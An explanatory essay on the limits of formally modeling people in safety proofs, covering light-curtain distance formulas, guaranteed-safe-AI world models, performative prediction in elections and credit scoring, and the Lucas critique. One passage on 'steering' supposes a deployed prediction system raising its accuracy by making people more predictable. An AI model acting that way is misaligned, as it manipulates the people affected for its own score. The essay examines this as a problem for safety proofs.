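# Whether human behavior and social systems can be formally modeled for safety proofs

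## What a safety proof must assume about people

A formal proof of safety is a mathematical argument that a system will stay out of some dangerous condition, or will enter it with no more than a stated probability. The proof is about a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, so it applies to the real world only as far as that description is accurate. If the surroundings include people, the description must include some account of what they do. Economists and engineers have tried for decades to write such accounts. The need for them has become pressing in AI safety too, where some researchers hope to prove that powerful AI systems will not cause harm.

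A proof about a system depends on a description of that system, even when it includes no people. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the innermost layer of software on a computer, and its developers have a machine-checked proof that its code does what they specified. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof assumes that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code are correct, that the hardware works as the model predicts, and that some 1,200 lines of start-up code have worked correctly. The developers' proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in the model, which they know omits some, including timing. They advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about its assumptions rather than its logic. The lecture slides in RWTH Aachen's *Quest for correctness* give the general rule that model-based verification is "only as good as the model of the system".

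Until recently, the obstacle to formal verification was the labor of writing proofs. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work of a kind that used to take experts years. The proofs apply only to inputs under 64 MB in a modeled processor and operating system, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes. If proofs come to require little labor, most of the remaining difficulty will be in describing the system formally.

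*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the problem into three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The *verifier* is the procedure that proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. The paper calls proposals to give AI systems quantitative guarantees in this way *guaranteed safe AI*. The world model only has to cover the effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, allow too many possibilities rather than too few.

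### A hand and a light curtain

A factory press shows all of this on a small scale. A light curtain is a row of light beams in front of the press, and when a hand breaks a beam the control system stops the machine. Stopping takes time, so the curtain has to stand far enough away that the hand cannot get there first. The international standard for that distance is ISO 13855, whose current edition is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024). The formula, as the equipment maker Pilz sets it out in Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, is

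S = (K × T) + D + Z

where S is the distance, K the speed of approach and T the time from detection until the machine is safe. D (the standard writes it DDS) is how far a body part can get through or past the curtain before the curtain reacts, and Z is a margin for such things as measurement error and weakening brakes. K is 2.0 meters per second for hands and arms and 1.6 for walking. If the hand speed gives a distance above half a meter, the designer may use 1.6 instead, provided the result does not fall below half a meter.

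A hypothetical press needs 0.5 seconds to stop. Using the hand speed gives a distance of 1.0 meter, which is over the threshold, so the designer may recalculate at 1.6 meters per second and get 0.8 meters before adding the two supplements.

A hand that moves no faster than K travels at most K × T in time T. If the hazard is farther away than K × T plus the supplements, the press stops before the hand arrives. The world model is a machine that stops within T and a person who approaches no faster than K. The specification is that no part of the body reaches the hazard while the press is moving. A person can verify the proof by hand because it requires only simple arithmetic.

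The model does not include the worker's intentions. The distance protects a worker who is careful, bored, in a hurry or even reaching in on purpose, as long as the curtain works and the hand stays below the top speed.

The ISO standard's model explicitly excludes running, jumping and falling, and applies to people aged 14 and over. Designers must confirm that their application fits these assumptions and consider whether someone could reach over, under, around or through the safeguard.

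ISO calls its speed values "time tested and proven in practical experience", but the history of the American equivalent is less reassuring. The *Machine Guarding eTool* from OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, gives a legal formula that multiplies the stopping time by 63 inches per second, which is again 1.6 meters per second. *Evaluating the OSHA hand speed constant for stamping press applications* (Garnett, Davis and colleagues, 2018) traces that constant to a 1935 German experiment in which Löbl timed five men over 79 trials. He took the fastest speed, 1.58 meters per second, and rounded it up, thinking it was the fastest a human hand could move.

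Garnett and colleagues then used motion-capture cameras to film 60 students reaching from the start buttons of a mock press towards its die. The 95th-percentile speed was 1.51 meters per second from buttons at waist height, just under the constant, but 2.83 from buttons at shoulder height, where the constant would have protected fewer than one in ten students. The experiment tested start buttons, not light curtains, and the students faced a padded wooden frame with no moving parts, which may have made them bolder than press operators. But the paper also cites an experiment by Katoh and colleagues in which both younger and older men exceeded 1.6 meters per second with presence-sensing devices, a class that includes light curtains. At 2.83 meters per second, a hand covers 1.4 meters in the half second that the invented press needs to stop.

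### Four ways to represent a person

The model behind the light curtain allows the worker any movement up to a certain speed. It is a *nondeterministic model*, which lists what people might do without assigning probabilities, so the proof must hold for everything on the list. The result is a *worst-case bound*, a guarantee that covers all behavior within stated limits. A single case outside those limits falsifies the model. Before calculating percentiles, Garnett and colleagues removed one man from each set of measurements because outliers distort the statistics of small samples. The man removed from the shoulder-height data had reached 3.56 meters per second, and the man removed from the waist-height data 1.93. Removing them is defensible if the aim is to describe typical people, but a worst-case bound must cover the extremes, so their measurements are the most important in the experiment.

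Their own method used a *predictive model*, which assigns probabilities to what people will do. In this case it was a normal distribution fitted to the measured speeds. A distance based on its 95th percentile comes with a statistical guarantee, but about one person in twenty could still beat the machine. Because the model already allows for some fast hands, refuting it takes a series of observations with the wrong frequencies, say one person in five where the model allows one in twenty. The frequencies also apply only to particular people in particular conditions, and the model may not show when conditions change. Zou (2026) similarly argues in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that the world models AI systems learn from data can predict well but typically leave out the operating assumptions and limits on which a safety argument depends.

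Much work with machines follows a routine, which can be described formally in an *operator task model*. The model sets out the steps a trained person takes and mistakes they may make. A verifier can check the combinations of human steps and machine states and show that none leads to harm. The guarantee covers only the procedure and the mistakes the designer included, and any step outside that description can void it.

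An accident that OSHA's Omaha office investigated shows how easily that happens. According to OSHA's *Hazards Associated with the "Unintended (Double) Cycling" of Mechanical Power Presses* (2010), the press's two-hand controls stood 22 inches from the die, which satisfied the distance rule, and the press also had a presence-sensing device. Workers were supposed to clear jams with hand tools, but one reached in with his bare hand. The press made an unintended second stroke, and he lost three fingers. The sensing device should have prevented this, but the employer had wired it from the manufacturer's diagram, which was wrong. The press had also double-cycled four days earlier, and the maintenance staff had blamed a timer and replaced it. The distance calculation was correct, but it did not prevent the injury because the assumptions about the procedure and the machine failed at the same time.

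The remaining option is to represent the person as a player with goals, as game theory does. The proof then guarantees a certain outcome if people want what the model assumes and choose well among the moves it gives them. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss one version for AI, in which a person and a machine play a cooperative game for the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward is. The advantage of including goals is that the modeler can work out how people will respond when the system changes. The model fails if people want something else, are bad at getting what they want, or have a move that the modeler forgot.

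In factories, the overlooked action is disabling the safeguard. The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) surveyed 839 people, most of them safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports their average estimate that workers had defeated the safeguards on 27.2% of machines, and on 10% of machines permanently. The exact level is uncertain because these are estimates from people who chose to answer a survey on the subject. The motive is clearer. People defeat safeguards that slow a job down or make it impossible, most often when they are clearing a fault. Respondents thought light barriers and similar devices were defeated least often. Only 14.9% thought that workers defeated them frequently or permanently, compared with 45.4% for movable guards, and DGUV attributes this to their getting in the way less. So the light-curtain proof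 can ignore what the worker wants only while the worker has no strong reason to defeat the curtain.

### Probability and nondeterminism

Predictive and nondeterministic models are easy to confuse because both represent uncertainty about what a person will do next. Suppose a worker can reach into a machine from the left or the right, and a guard covers only the left. A predictive model might give the left a probability of 0.95, which leaves a 5% chance of exposure on each reach. The specification may or may not allow that risk. A nondeterministic model lists left and right without assigning probabilities. The proof must then hold for both, so it fails because the right is unguarded.

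Listing two possible actions is different from giving each a probability of one half. A thousand reaches from the left would refute the claim that each action happens half the time, but they would not be evidence against the list. A single reach from above would be, because that action isn't on the list. The two approaches can also be combined. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that an item on the list can itself be a probability distribution, in which case the verifier must check the specification against each distribution. For example, an engineer who knows only that an operator errs between 1% and 5% of the time can ask for a proof that holds at every rate in that range.

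A list covers people who change their habits, even deliberately, as long as the new habit is on the list. But every addition makes the proof harder or the machine less useful. To cover the fastest reach in the experiment, the designer of the invented press would have to move the curtain back to nearly 1.8 meters. A worker who loads parts by hand would then lose time on every cycle and have one more reason to switch the curtain off. If the list includes everything a body can physically do, such as climbing in behind the curtain, no distance is enough to prove the press safe. Probabilities allow an engineer to discount unlikely behavior and get a usable answer when the worst case can't be made safe, but that answer depends on numbers that somebody has to estimate correctly and keep accurate.

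### Small errors over many steps

The longer the system runs, the more accurate the model must be. Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound. Suppose a proof shows that a system meets its specification in the model for n steps, and that at each step the model goes wrong with probability at most e, given that it has been right so far. Then the model stays right for all n steps with probability at least (1 − e)ⁿ. The proof applies while the model is right, so the real system is safe for those n steps with at least that probability.

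With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the lower bound on the probability of safety is about 0.37, even though an error rate of one in a thousand would be excellent for almost any model of human behavior. To guarantee 99% over the same number of steps, e would have to be about one in 100,000. The true probability may be far higher than the bound, because many wrong predictions about people hurt nobody, but the proof cannot assume that the errors will be harmless.

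The formula also treats e as a constant. That is often a fair approximation for a brake, but people learn about the system and adjust to it. Dalrymple and colleagues mention drivers who might become more aggressive around automated cars once they are used to them, in which case a safety assessment from the early miles might no longer hold. Suppose e is 0.001 for the first 500 steps, then rises to 0.005 as people adapt (the numbers are again invented). The bound falls from 0.37 to about 0.05, and no amount of data from the first 500 steps would have revealed the change. A worst-case bound still holds as long as the new behavior stays within the assumed limits, but disabling the curtain falls outside them.

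We have to ask of any proof or prediction that depends on people what it assumed about them, what followed from the assumption, and whether the assumption held. This applies to an election forecast or a central bank's model as much as to a press.

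## Election forecasts and other predictions that change their own outcome

A poll published before an election can change the result. Some voters join the side that the poll shows ahead (the *bandwagon effect*), and others move to the side that is behind (the *underdog effect*). So a pollster whose model of the electorate is perfect except that it omits voters' reactions to the poll can still publish a wrong number. This is an instance of *reflexivity*, which means that beliefs and predictions about a social system change how it behaves. The same difficulty arises for a safety proof whenever the people in the world model can find out what the system it covers predicts or how that system makes decisions.

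The sociologist Robert K. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, imagined a sound bank that is rumored in 1932 to be insolvent. Depositors line up to withdraw their money, the lines alarm other depositors, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. Merton called this a *self-fulfilling prophecy*, a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. Whoever started the rumor can then cite the failure as proof. By contrast, predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. Merton also mentioned predictions that defeat themselves. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, give the example of a traffic service that predicts a quiet road, which drivers then fill.

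According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928, twenty years before Merton, that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would set off activity that changed the outcome, so theory and statistics alone could not produce a valid one. Karl Popper later named the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the *Oedipus effect* and counted it among the obstacles to exact prediction in social science. The investor George Soros applied the idea to financial markets. In his account, traders' beliefs move a company's share price, which then changes the company, because a firm with expensive shares can raise money easily. This makes the beliefs look better founded than they were, until the process reverses.

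### A forecast that is still right after publication

Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in a paper from the same year, answered Morgenstern. They asked whether a forecaster who knows how the public will react can find a number that is still right after publication. Grunberg and Modigliani dealt with market prices, and Simon dealt with election forecasts. Write R(p) for the outcome when the forecaster publishes p. The forecast is right if R(p) = p, which makes p a *fixed point* of R.

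R has at least one fixed point if it is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, and if the forecast and outcome stay within the same limits, as vote shares do. The gap R(p) − p is positive or zero when the forecast is 0%, because the outcome cannot be lower than that, and negative or zero when the forecast is 100%, because the outcome cannot be higher. Since the gap changes continuously, it must be zero for some forecast from 0% to 100%, and that forecast comes true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for forecasts of several quantities at once.

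In an invented election, a candidate gets 48% of the vote if the published forecast is 50%. Each point by which the forecast differs from 50% moves the vote by a fifth of a point in the same direction, so

R(p) = 0.48 + 0.2(p − 0.5)

If no forecast were published, the candidate would get 48% of the vote. A pollster who publishes 48% will be wrong, because the bandwagon effect then lowers the candidate's share to 47.6%. If R(p) is the vote share that results from publishing forecast p, solving R(p) = p gives 47.5%. If the pollster publishes that figure, the bandwagon effect lowers the candidate's share by half a point, to 47.5%, and the forecast is correct.

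The candidate's supporters could instead turn out in force when they think they are losing and relax otherwise, so that the vote is 52% if the forecast is below 50% and 47% if it is 50% or more. No published number is then right, and every forecast except an exact tie names the wrong winner. The 1954 argument fails here because the vote drops abruptly when the forecast reaches 50%.

Researchers disagree about how often real reactions jump. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), the argument has survived several attacks on its logic, but some critics think social reactions are so rarely continuous that the theorem seldom applies. In a large electorate, voters have many different thresholds, and their individual jumps may average out. Institutions are more likely to produce a sharp break. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*,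 gives the example of school counselors who give extra attention to students whose predicted chances are below a fixed cutoff. Students just above the cutoff don't get this help, so the outcome can jump there.

Continuity also does not determine how many fixed points there are. In Merton's story, a forecast that hardly anyone will withdraw money comes true if depositors believe it, and so does a forecast that everyone will. A forecaster who publishes either one helps choose the outcome. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* connects this with the "sunspot" equilibria that economists studied in the 1980s, in which the result depends on a shared belief that need not be related to economic fundamentals.

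Even when there is a single fixed point, the forecaster has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that this requires knowing R exactly, including how far people will believe the forecast. Researchers still dispute even whether early leaders usually gain or lose ground, as *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* notes, and the answer may depend on the country and on whether voters are reacting to polls or to early results. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, link bandwagons to mental shortcuts and support for underdogs to a concern for fairness, so both effects could occur in one electorate. If the pollster in the invented election assumes a bandwagon and the voters favor underdogs just as strongly, the forecast of 47.5% produces a vote of 48.5%, a one-point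 error that is tolerable in most elections but not in a close one.

Errors can also accumulate when people react to forecasts repeatedly. Palacio-Vera cites Rothschild's 1964 extension of Grunberg and Modigliani's work, which models suppliers of a farm product who decide how much to produce based on the price they expect. With perfect public forecasts, the price swings shrink until the price settles, provided the market is stable to begin with. With imperfect forecasts, it never settles. But in Palacio-Vera's own model, a forecaster can be right without knowing how many people believe the forecast if enough people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding traffic. If everyone copies everyone else, as in a bank run, whether the forecaster is right depends on their credibility.

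Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a richer model of the economy, in which people trade in markets under uncertainty. He found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### Forecasting at random

Perdomo's 2025 paper drops the continuity assumption by letting the forecaster choose at random between forecasts. In the invented election with the jump, suppose the pollster publishes 49.9% with probability 0.6 and 50% with probability 0.4. The vote is 52% in the first case and 47% in the second, so the average vote is 50% and the average forecast is 49.94%. Over many such elections, the forecasts would be almost perfectly *calibrated*, meaning that they match the outcomes on average, but each one would be wrong by two or three points.

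With Perdomo's method, the forecaster does not need to know R in advance. The forecaster publishes a forecast, observes the result and repeats. One algorithm for this weights the errors of earlier forecasts, giving most weight to similar ones, and picks the next forecast so that the weighted errors cancel. At the end, the forecaster picks one at random from all the forecasting rules used. The average error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, about as fast as in ordinary statistics, where nobody reacts to the forecast. This works even if the reaction changes abruptly from one forecast to the next, as long as outcomes stay within a fixed range and the same forecast would always produce the same reaction. A bank that scores thousands of loans could come close to those conditions, but elections are too few and too different from one another for the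 method to work.

Perdomo also shows that calibrated forecasts can be uninformative. In his example, an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. Mixing forecasts of 50% and slightly more than 50% gives calibrated predictions that are no more informative than a coin toss. A forecaster who always said 0% would be right 99% of the time, because the event would then happen only 1% of the time. The calibrated forecasts have the largest average squared error of any forecasts in the example.

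### Retraining on data that the model has changed

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought the problem into machine learning with *Performative Prediction*, a mathematical study of predictions that alter the data they are meant to predict. Their opening example is a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges a high interest rate because of it, and so makes default more likely. The bank makes a separate prediction for each customer rather than a single public forecast.

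The central device is the *distribution map* D(θ), which gives the distribution of people's characteristics and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters θ. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D is the same for every θ. Perdomo and colleagues let it vary but limit how fast. The map has *sensitivity* ε if changing the parameters by a distance d changes the distribution by at most εd. They measure the change in distribution by the average distance one would have to move the data points to turn the old distribution into the new one. In the invented election with the smooth reaction, ε is 0.2.

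When a model's predictions affect outcomes, it can be the best model in two senses. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would make smaller errors on the data that this model produces. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would make smaller errors on the data that the other model would itself produce. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic works for students. Suppose that, if teachers see a forecast of 50% for everyone, 70% of one group pass a test and 30% of another equally large group do. Raising or lowering a group's forecast by 10 points moves its pass rate by 2 points in the same direction. Forecasts of 75% and 25% are then stable, because they match the pass rates they produce. But forecasts of 83% and 17% have a lower average squared error, 0.183 compared with 0.188, although only 77% of the stronger group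 pass. The exaggerated forecasts drive the groups further apart, which makes individual results easier to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to learning. A safety proof has to account for it, because a system optimized for accuracy after deployment can improve its score by making people more predictable, whether or not that is good for them.

In practice, companies usually respond to shifting data by retraining. They put a model to use, collect new data, fit the best model to it and start again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges to a unique stable model if

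ε < γ / β

where γ and β describe the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. γ is its *strong convexity*, the minimum rate at which the loss curves upward as the parameters move away from the best fit. β is its *smoothness*, a limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change. If the model changes by d, the data change by at most εd, and the slope of the loss by at most βεd. Because the loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ, the new best fit moves by at most βεd/γ. As long as βε/γ is less than one, each round of retraining changes the model less than the round before.

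For squared error in the invented election, γ equals β, so retraining converges if a one-point change in the forecast moves the vote by less than one point. A pollster who starts with a forecast of 50% and uses each result as the next forecast would publish 48%, then 47.6%, then 47.52%. With the jumping electorate, the same pollster would alternate between 47% and 52% forever. Perdomo and colleagues also construct cases in which retraining fails to converge when the loss lacks strong convexity or smoothness, or when ε reaches γ/β.

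Retraining can converge to a bad model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when people react weakly and the loss has suitable properties. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, and retraining converges to the model with the largest error of any model.

The most recent theory drops the restrictions on how people react. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), any learning algorithm with vanishing regret produces a stable mixture of models. *Regret* is the difference between an algorithm's accumulated loss and that of the best single model in hindsight. Unlike Perdomo's 2025 theorem, which covers only predictions that change outcomes, this result also covers predictions that change people's characteristics. Both results give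 a random mixture, however, and a stable mixture may still be far from optimal.

### Credit scores and strategic applicants

In *strategic classification*, which Moritz Hardt and three coauthors studied under that name in 2016, people react because they want a better decision, whereas the distribution map does not explain why they react. For example, a bank chooses a scoring rule, and applicants then change their details if the benefit outweighs the effort.

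Suppose a bank's risk score goes up by half a point for each open credit line (the numbers are invented). Closing d lines lowers an applicant's score by d/2 points and takes effort the applicant values at d²/4 points. The reduction minus the effort is largest at d = 1, so every applicant closes one line. They are as likely to default as before, but the score now understates each applicant's risk by half a point. If the bank doubles the weight on credit lines, each applicant closes two.

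If everyone makes the same change, the bank can correct for it by adding the missing points back. But some people can rearrange their finances more easily than others, so the score partly measures that ability. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the changes don't affect the chance of default. That is plausible when an applicant closes an unused credit line, but paying off debts makes default less likely.

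They tested retraining in a simulation of this kind. Its starting data came from a real credit-scoring data set, but a formula determined how applicants reacted, so the simulation is not evidence of how borrowers behave.

According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), the two approaches differ mainly in their assumptions. Strategic classification specifies what people want, while performative prediction assumes only that their reactions are smooth. Sensitivity therefore limits how far people move, whatever their reasons, much like the top hand speed in the light-curtain calculation.

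### How far predictions have moved real outcomes

Whether anyone can state such a limit depends on how strongly people react. The cleanest evidence comes from experiments that changed people's beliefs and left everything else alone. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs 2011) reviews several. In one, Salganik and Watts let visitors to a website listen to and download songs, and showed them how often others had downloaded each one. Partway through, they inverted the ranking, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. Downloads then rose for the least popular songs and fell for the most popular. The very best of the originally popular songs gradually climbed back, however, so the false ranking fulfilled itself only in part.

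Other researchers told teachers that certain students, actually chosen at random, had unusual potential. In a meta-analysis of such experiments, when teachers heard this at the start of the school year, those students later scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on IQ tests than the rest. That put 63% of them above the other students' median. A statistical study of mathematics classes in Michigan found that teachers' expectations had similarly modest effects on average, but much larger ones for African American students. For them, going from a teacher's lowest expectation to the highest predicted a rise in grade from C to B+. In the same data, teachers' expectations mostly matched students' earlier performance, so teachers held few false expectations that could become self-fulfilling.

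Biggs finds little evidence that bank runs often destroyed solvent banks, as a run does in Merton's parable. Even in the Chicago panic of 1932, where the parable is set, the banks that failed already differed financially from those that survived. Runs did force sound American banks to suspend withdrawals, and by one estimate that Biggs cites, state deposit insurance halved the number of such suspensions in the 1920s.

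The best-known case from finance concerns options, contracts that give the holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price. *An Equation and Its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) describes how Fischer Black and Myron Scholes found a formula for pricing options. An investor who holds an option can offset its risk by selling borrowed shares and adjusting the number as the price moves. Black and Scholes argued that this combination should earn only the interest rate on a riskless investment, and derived the option's price from that. Robert C. Merton, the son of the sociologist, developed the theory with more rigorous mathematics.

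In *Constructing a market, performing theory*, MacKenzie and Millo (2003) studied the Chicago Board Options Exchange, where the Black-Scholes option-pricing formula was highly successful between 1973 and 1987. They conclude that it succeeded because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate and because traders used it to look for mispriced options, not because it described a pattern that prices already had. When a trader sells an option priced above the formula's value, the sale helps push the price down toward that value.

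This historical argument has no control group, since no comparable exchange operated without the formula. MacKenzie himself calls the effect plausible but not certain in a column reposted by Today in the Markets. Using a model can also undermine the model's own assumptions, an effect MacKenzie and Bamford name in the title of their paper, *Counterperformativity*.

### Proofs at a fixed point and around it

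A world model that includes the public's reaction stays accurate at a fixed point, even after people learn what it predicts. A verifier can then check the safety specification against the outcome that will follow. The check is still necessary because the accurately predicted outcome may be a disaster, such as a bank run. If there are several fixed points, the proof has to cover each one the system might reach, or show which one it will reach. A random mixture of forecasts supports only a guarantee about averages, which is too weak if a single bad outcome is unacceptable.

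A limit on how much voters react to a forecast can give a stronger proof without anyone finding the fixed point. Suppose we want to prove that the candidate in the invented election loses. The verifier knows only that publishing a forecast moves the candidate's vote away from 48%, in either direction, by at most a fifth of the distance between the forecast and 50%. For any forecast from 41% to 59%, the vote is then at most 49.8% and the candidate loses. The proof covers bandwagon effects, underdog effects and sudden jumps within the limit, even if the forecast is wrong. It fails for a forecast of 65%, which could raise the vote by three points and give the candidate a majority.

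The fifth is the difficult one to justify. A limit based on the average student in Michigan would have been far too low for the students who reacted most. The limit must also hold for as long as the system is in use. The distribution map in the 2020 paper depends only on the current model, so the same model always produces the same data, however long people have lived with it. The Chicago traders built the formula into their work over years, so measuring their reactions in 1973 would have missed most of its eventual effect.

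## The Phillips curve and the Lucas critique

Government policy can change people's behavior much as a published forecast can, because people act on what they expect the government to do. Macroeconomists began to take this problem seriously after using a statistical relation between inflation and unemployment to choose policy. In 1958, A. W. Phillips published a study of British wages and unemployment from 1861 to 1957, in which wages tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow applied the idea to American policy in 1960, and economists soon drew the *Phillips curve* with price inflation in place of wage growth. The curve seemed to imply that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation.

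Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps objected in the late 1960s that a permanent change in inflation would not affect average unemployment, because workers and firms would come to expect the new rate and build it into wages and prices. Economists tested this *natural rate hypothesis* by simulating different inflation policies in the large forecasting models of the day. Robert Lucas wrote in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the results all went against the hypothesis.

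In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment rose together in the United States, which should not have happened if the curve had not shifted. Lucas noted that estimated Phillips curves had roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation, but not the unfavorable shift in the curve that followed. Economists now call his explanation the *Lucas critique*.

### How the curve shifts

In an invented economy, unemployment in percent is

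u = 5 − 0.5(π − πᵉ)

where π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expect. Unemployment falls below 5% only when inflation is higher than people expected. In the historical data, inflation varied but people always expected 2%, so an economist who fits a line to inflation and unemployment gets

u = 6 − 0.5π

On this evidence, 6% inflation should bring unemployment down to 3%. If the government raises inflation to 6%, unemployment does fall to 3% at first. Then people come to expect 6% inflation, and unemployment returns to 5% while inflation stays at 6%.

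The line is now u = 8 − 0.5π. Getting unemployment back to 3% would take 10% inflation, and keeping it there would take 14% once people expected 10%. If the government instead lowers inflation to 4% while people still expect 6%, unemployment rises to 6%. The economy began with 2% inflation and 5% unemployment, so both are now higher, as happened in the United States in the 1970s.

The economist made no statistical mistake. The 6 in the equation is 5 plus half of expected inflation, and expected inflation was constant during those years, so more data from the same years would have confirmed the line.

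Lucas's general argument concerns models of the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

where y describes the state of the economy, x includes the government's policy, ε stands for random shocks and θ is a list of coefficients. Economists estimated θ from past data and then evaluated a new policy by changing x and leaving θ alone. But θ summarizes people's decisions about how much to save, when to buy machines and what prices to ask. Those decisions depend on what people expect, and sensible expectations depend on the rule the government follows. A new rule therefore changes expectations, then decisions, and then θ. Lucas writes the coefficients as θ(λ), where λ describes the policy rule. To compare policies, an economist needs to know this whole function, and data from a single policy give only one point on it. In the invented economy, if λ is the inflation rate the government aims for and people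 learn to expect it, the intercept is 5 + 0.5λ.

The slope of the Phillips curve can change too. In Lucas's model, sellers see the price of their own product but not the general price level. When their price goes up, they can't tell whether demand for the product has risen, which is a reason to produce more, or whether all prices have. They judge by how much each has varied in the past. If policy makes inflation more erratic, sellers attribute more of any price rise to inflation, and the same inflation surprise raises output by less.

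Lucas also estimated how large the errors could be. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had calculated how a tax credit for new equipment affects investment, assuming that firms believe every tax change is permanent. But a credit meant to fight recessions is temporary, and a firm that expects it to end has an extra reason to buy now. Lucas assumed a 14% cost of capital and 15% depreciation. If the credit is off for five years and on for one, on average, switching it on raises firms' desired capital stock about 4.5 times as much as Hall and Jorgenson's assumption implies. For a credit that comes and goes every year, the ratio is about 7.

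Lucas did not dispute that the models forecast well over short periods. Forecasters made little use of data from before 1947, kept re-estimating their equations, and adjusted the intercepts to match recent errors. These habits let the coefficients follow gradual changes in the economy, which improves the forecast for the next quarter, but they don't show how the coefficients would change under a policy that nobody has tried.

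Two models that fit the existing data equally well can give different predictions about a new policy. *A Note on the Identification Step* (2026) re-examines such a pair from a paper by Beraja. The models are indistinguishable while the central bank follows its old rule, but their predictions differ if it stops reacting to output. The note corrects one prediction of how strongly output would respond to a demand shock, from 5.32 to 3.51 (the figure under the old rule is 1.70), but the two models' predictions still differ. A verifier that accepted either model because it fit the data could therefore prove something false about the new rule.

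### Models built on preferences and technology

The usual remedy is to look for *policy-invariant parameters*, quantities that stay the same when the policy changes. The main candidates describe preferences, such as how much people value leisure compared with income, and technology, such as how much a firm can produce with given labor and machines. The modeler assumes that households and firms make the best choices they can, and works out their decisions again for each policy. Most of these models also assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's expectations match the probabilities in the model itself, so the model's account of the economy is a fixed point. Macroeconomists call the modern versions *dynamic stochastic general equilibrium* (DSGE) models. By 2007, the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and several other central banks were estimating them, according to Fernández-Villaverde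 and Rubio-Ramírez (2008), in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*

Some economists think the same objection applies to the remedy. *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) points out that estimates of these "deep" parameters assume that everyone's plans are optimal and can all be carried out together. If that is false, the estimates may not match the true values. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, cites an argument by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that the critique also applies to the method Lucas and Thomas Sargent recommended for evaluating policy. He proposes also modeling how the policymaker chooses a policy.

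Whether the deep parameters are stable is an empirical question. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, compared two kinds of small model using US data from 1966 to 1997. Their backward-looking model predicted inflation and output from past values, like the models Lucas criticized. The forward-looking models, which other economists had derived from optimal choices, included expectations of the future. Estrella and Fuhrer then checked whether the parameters changed at three dates when the Federal Reserve changed its leadership or procedures, beginning with Paul Volcker's campaign against inflation in 1979.

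The backward-looking model passed, since differences as large as those observed would arise by chance at least 19% of the time if its parameters had never changed. For the simplest forward-looking model, that probability was less than one in ten million. A version with more elaborate error terms did better but still failed at the 5% level. Estrella and Fuhrer concluded that the Lucas effect "does not seem very large" in practice.

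When Estrella and Fuhrer let the break fall at any date instead of specifying it in advance, the backward-looking model also failed, though much less badly. The simple forward-looking model fit the data so poorly that its failure came entirely from a shift in average inflation and output, and the test provided little information about its other parameters. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the forward-looking models available in the 1990s than against the idea behind them. Estrella and Fuhrer also acknowledge that a model that has been stable through past policy changes may still break down after a larger one.

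Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez estimated a DSGE model whose parameters could drift. Like many such models, it gives each firm a fixed chance of reconsidering its price in any quarter. If that chance were policy-invariant, it should not change with inflation. But the estimated time between price revisions fell as inflation rose in the 1960s and 1970s, and lengthened again as inflation came down. This makes sense, because leaving a price unchanged costs a firm more when other prices are rising quickly. It also means that the supposedly policy-invariant parameter partly depends on monetary policy. Their evidence is imprecise, because they had only 184 quarters of data and let few parameters vary at a time.

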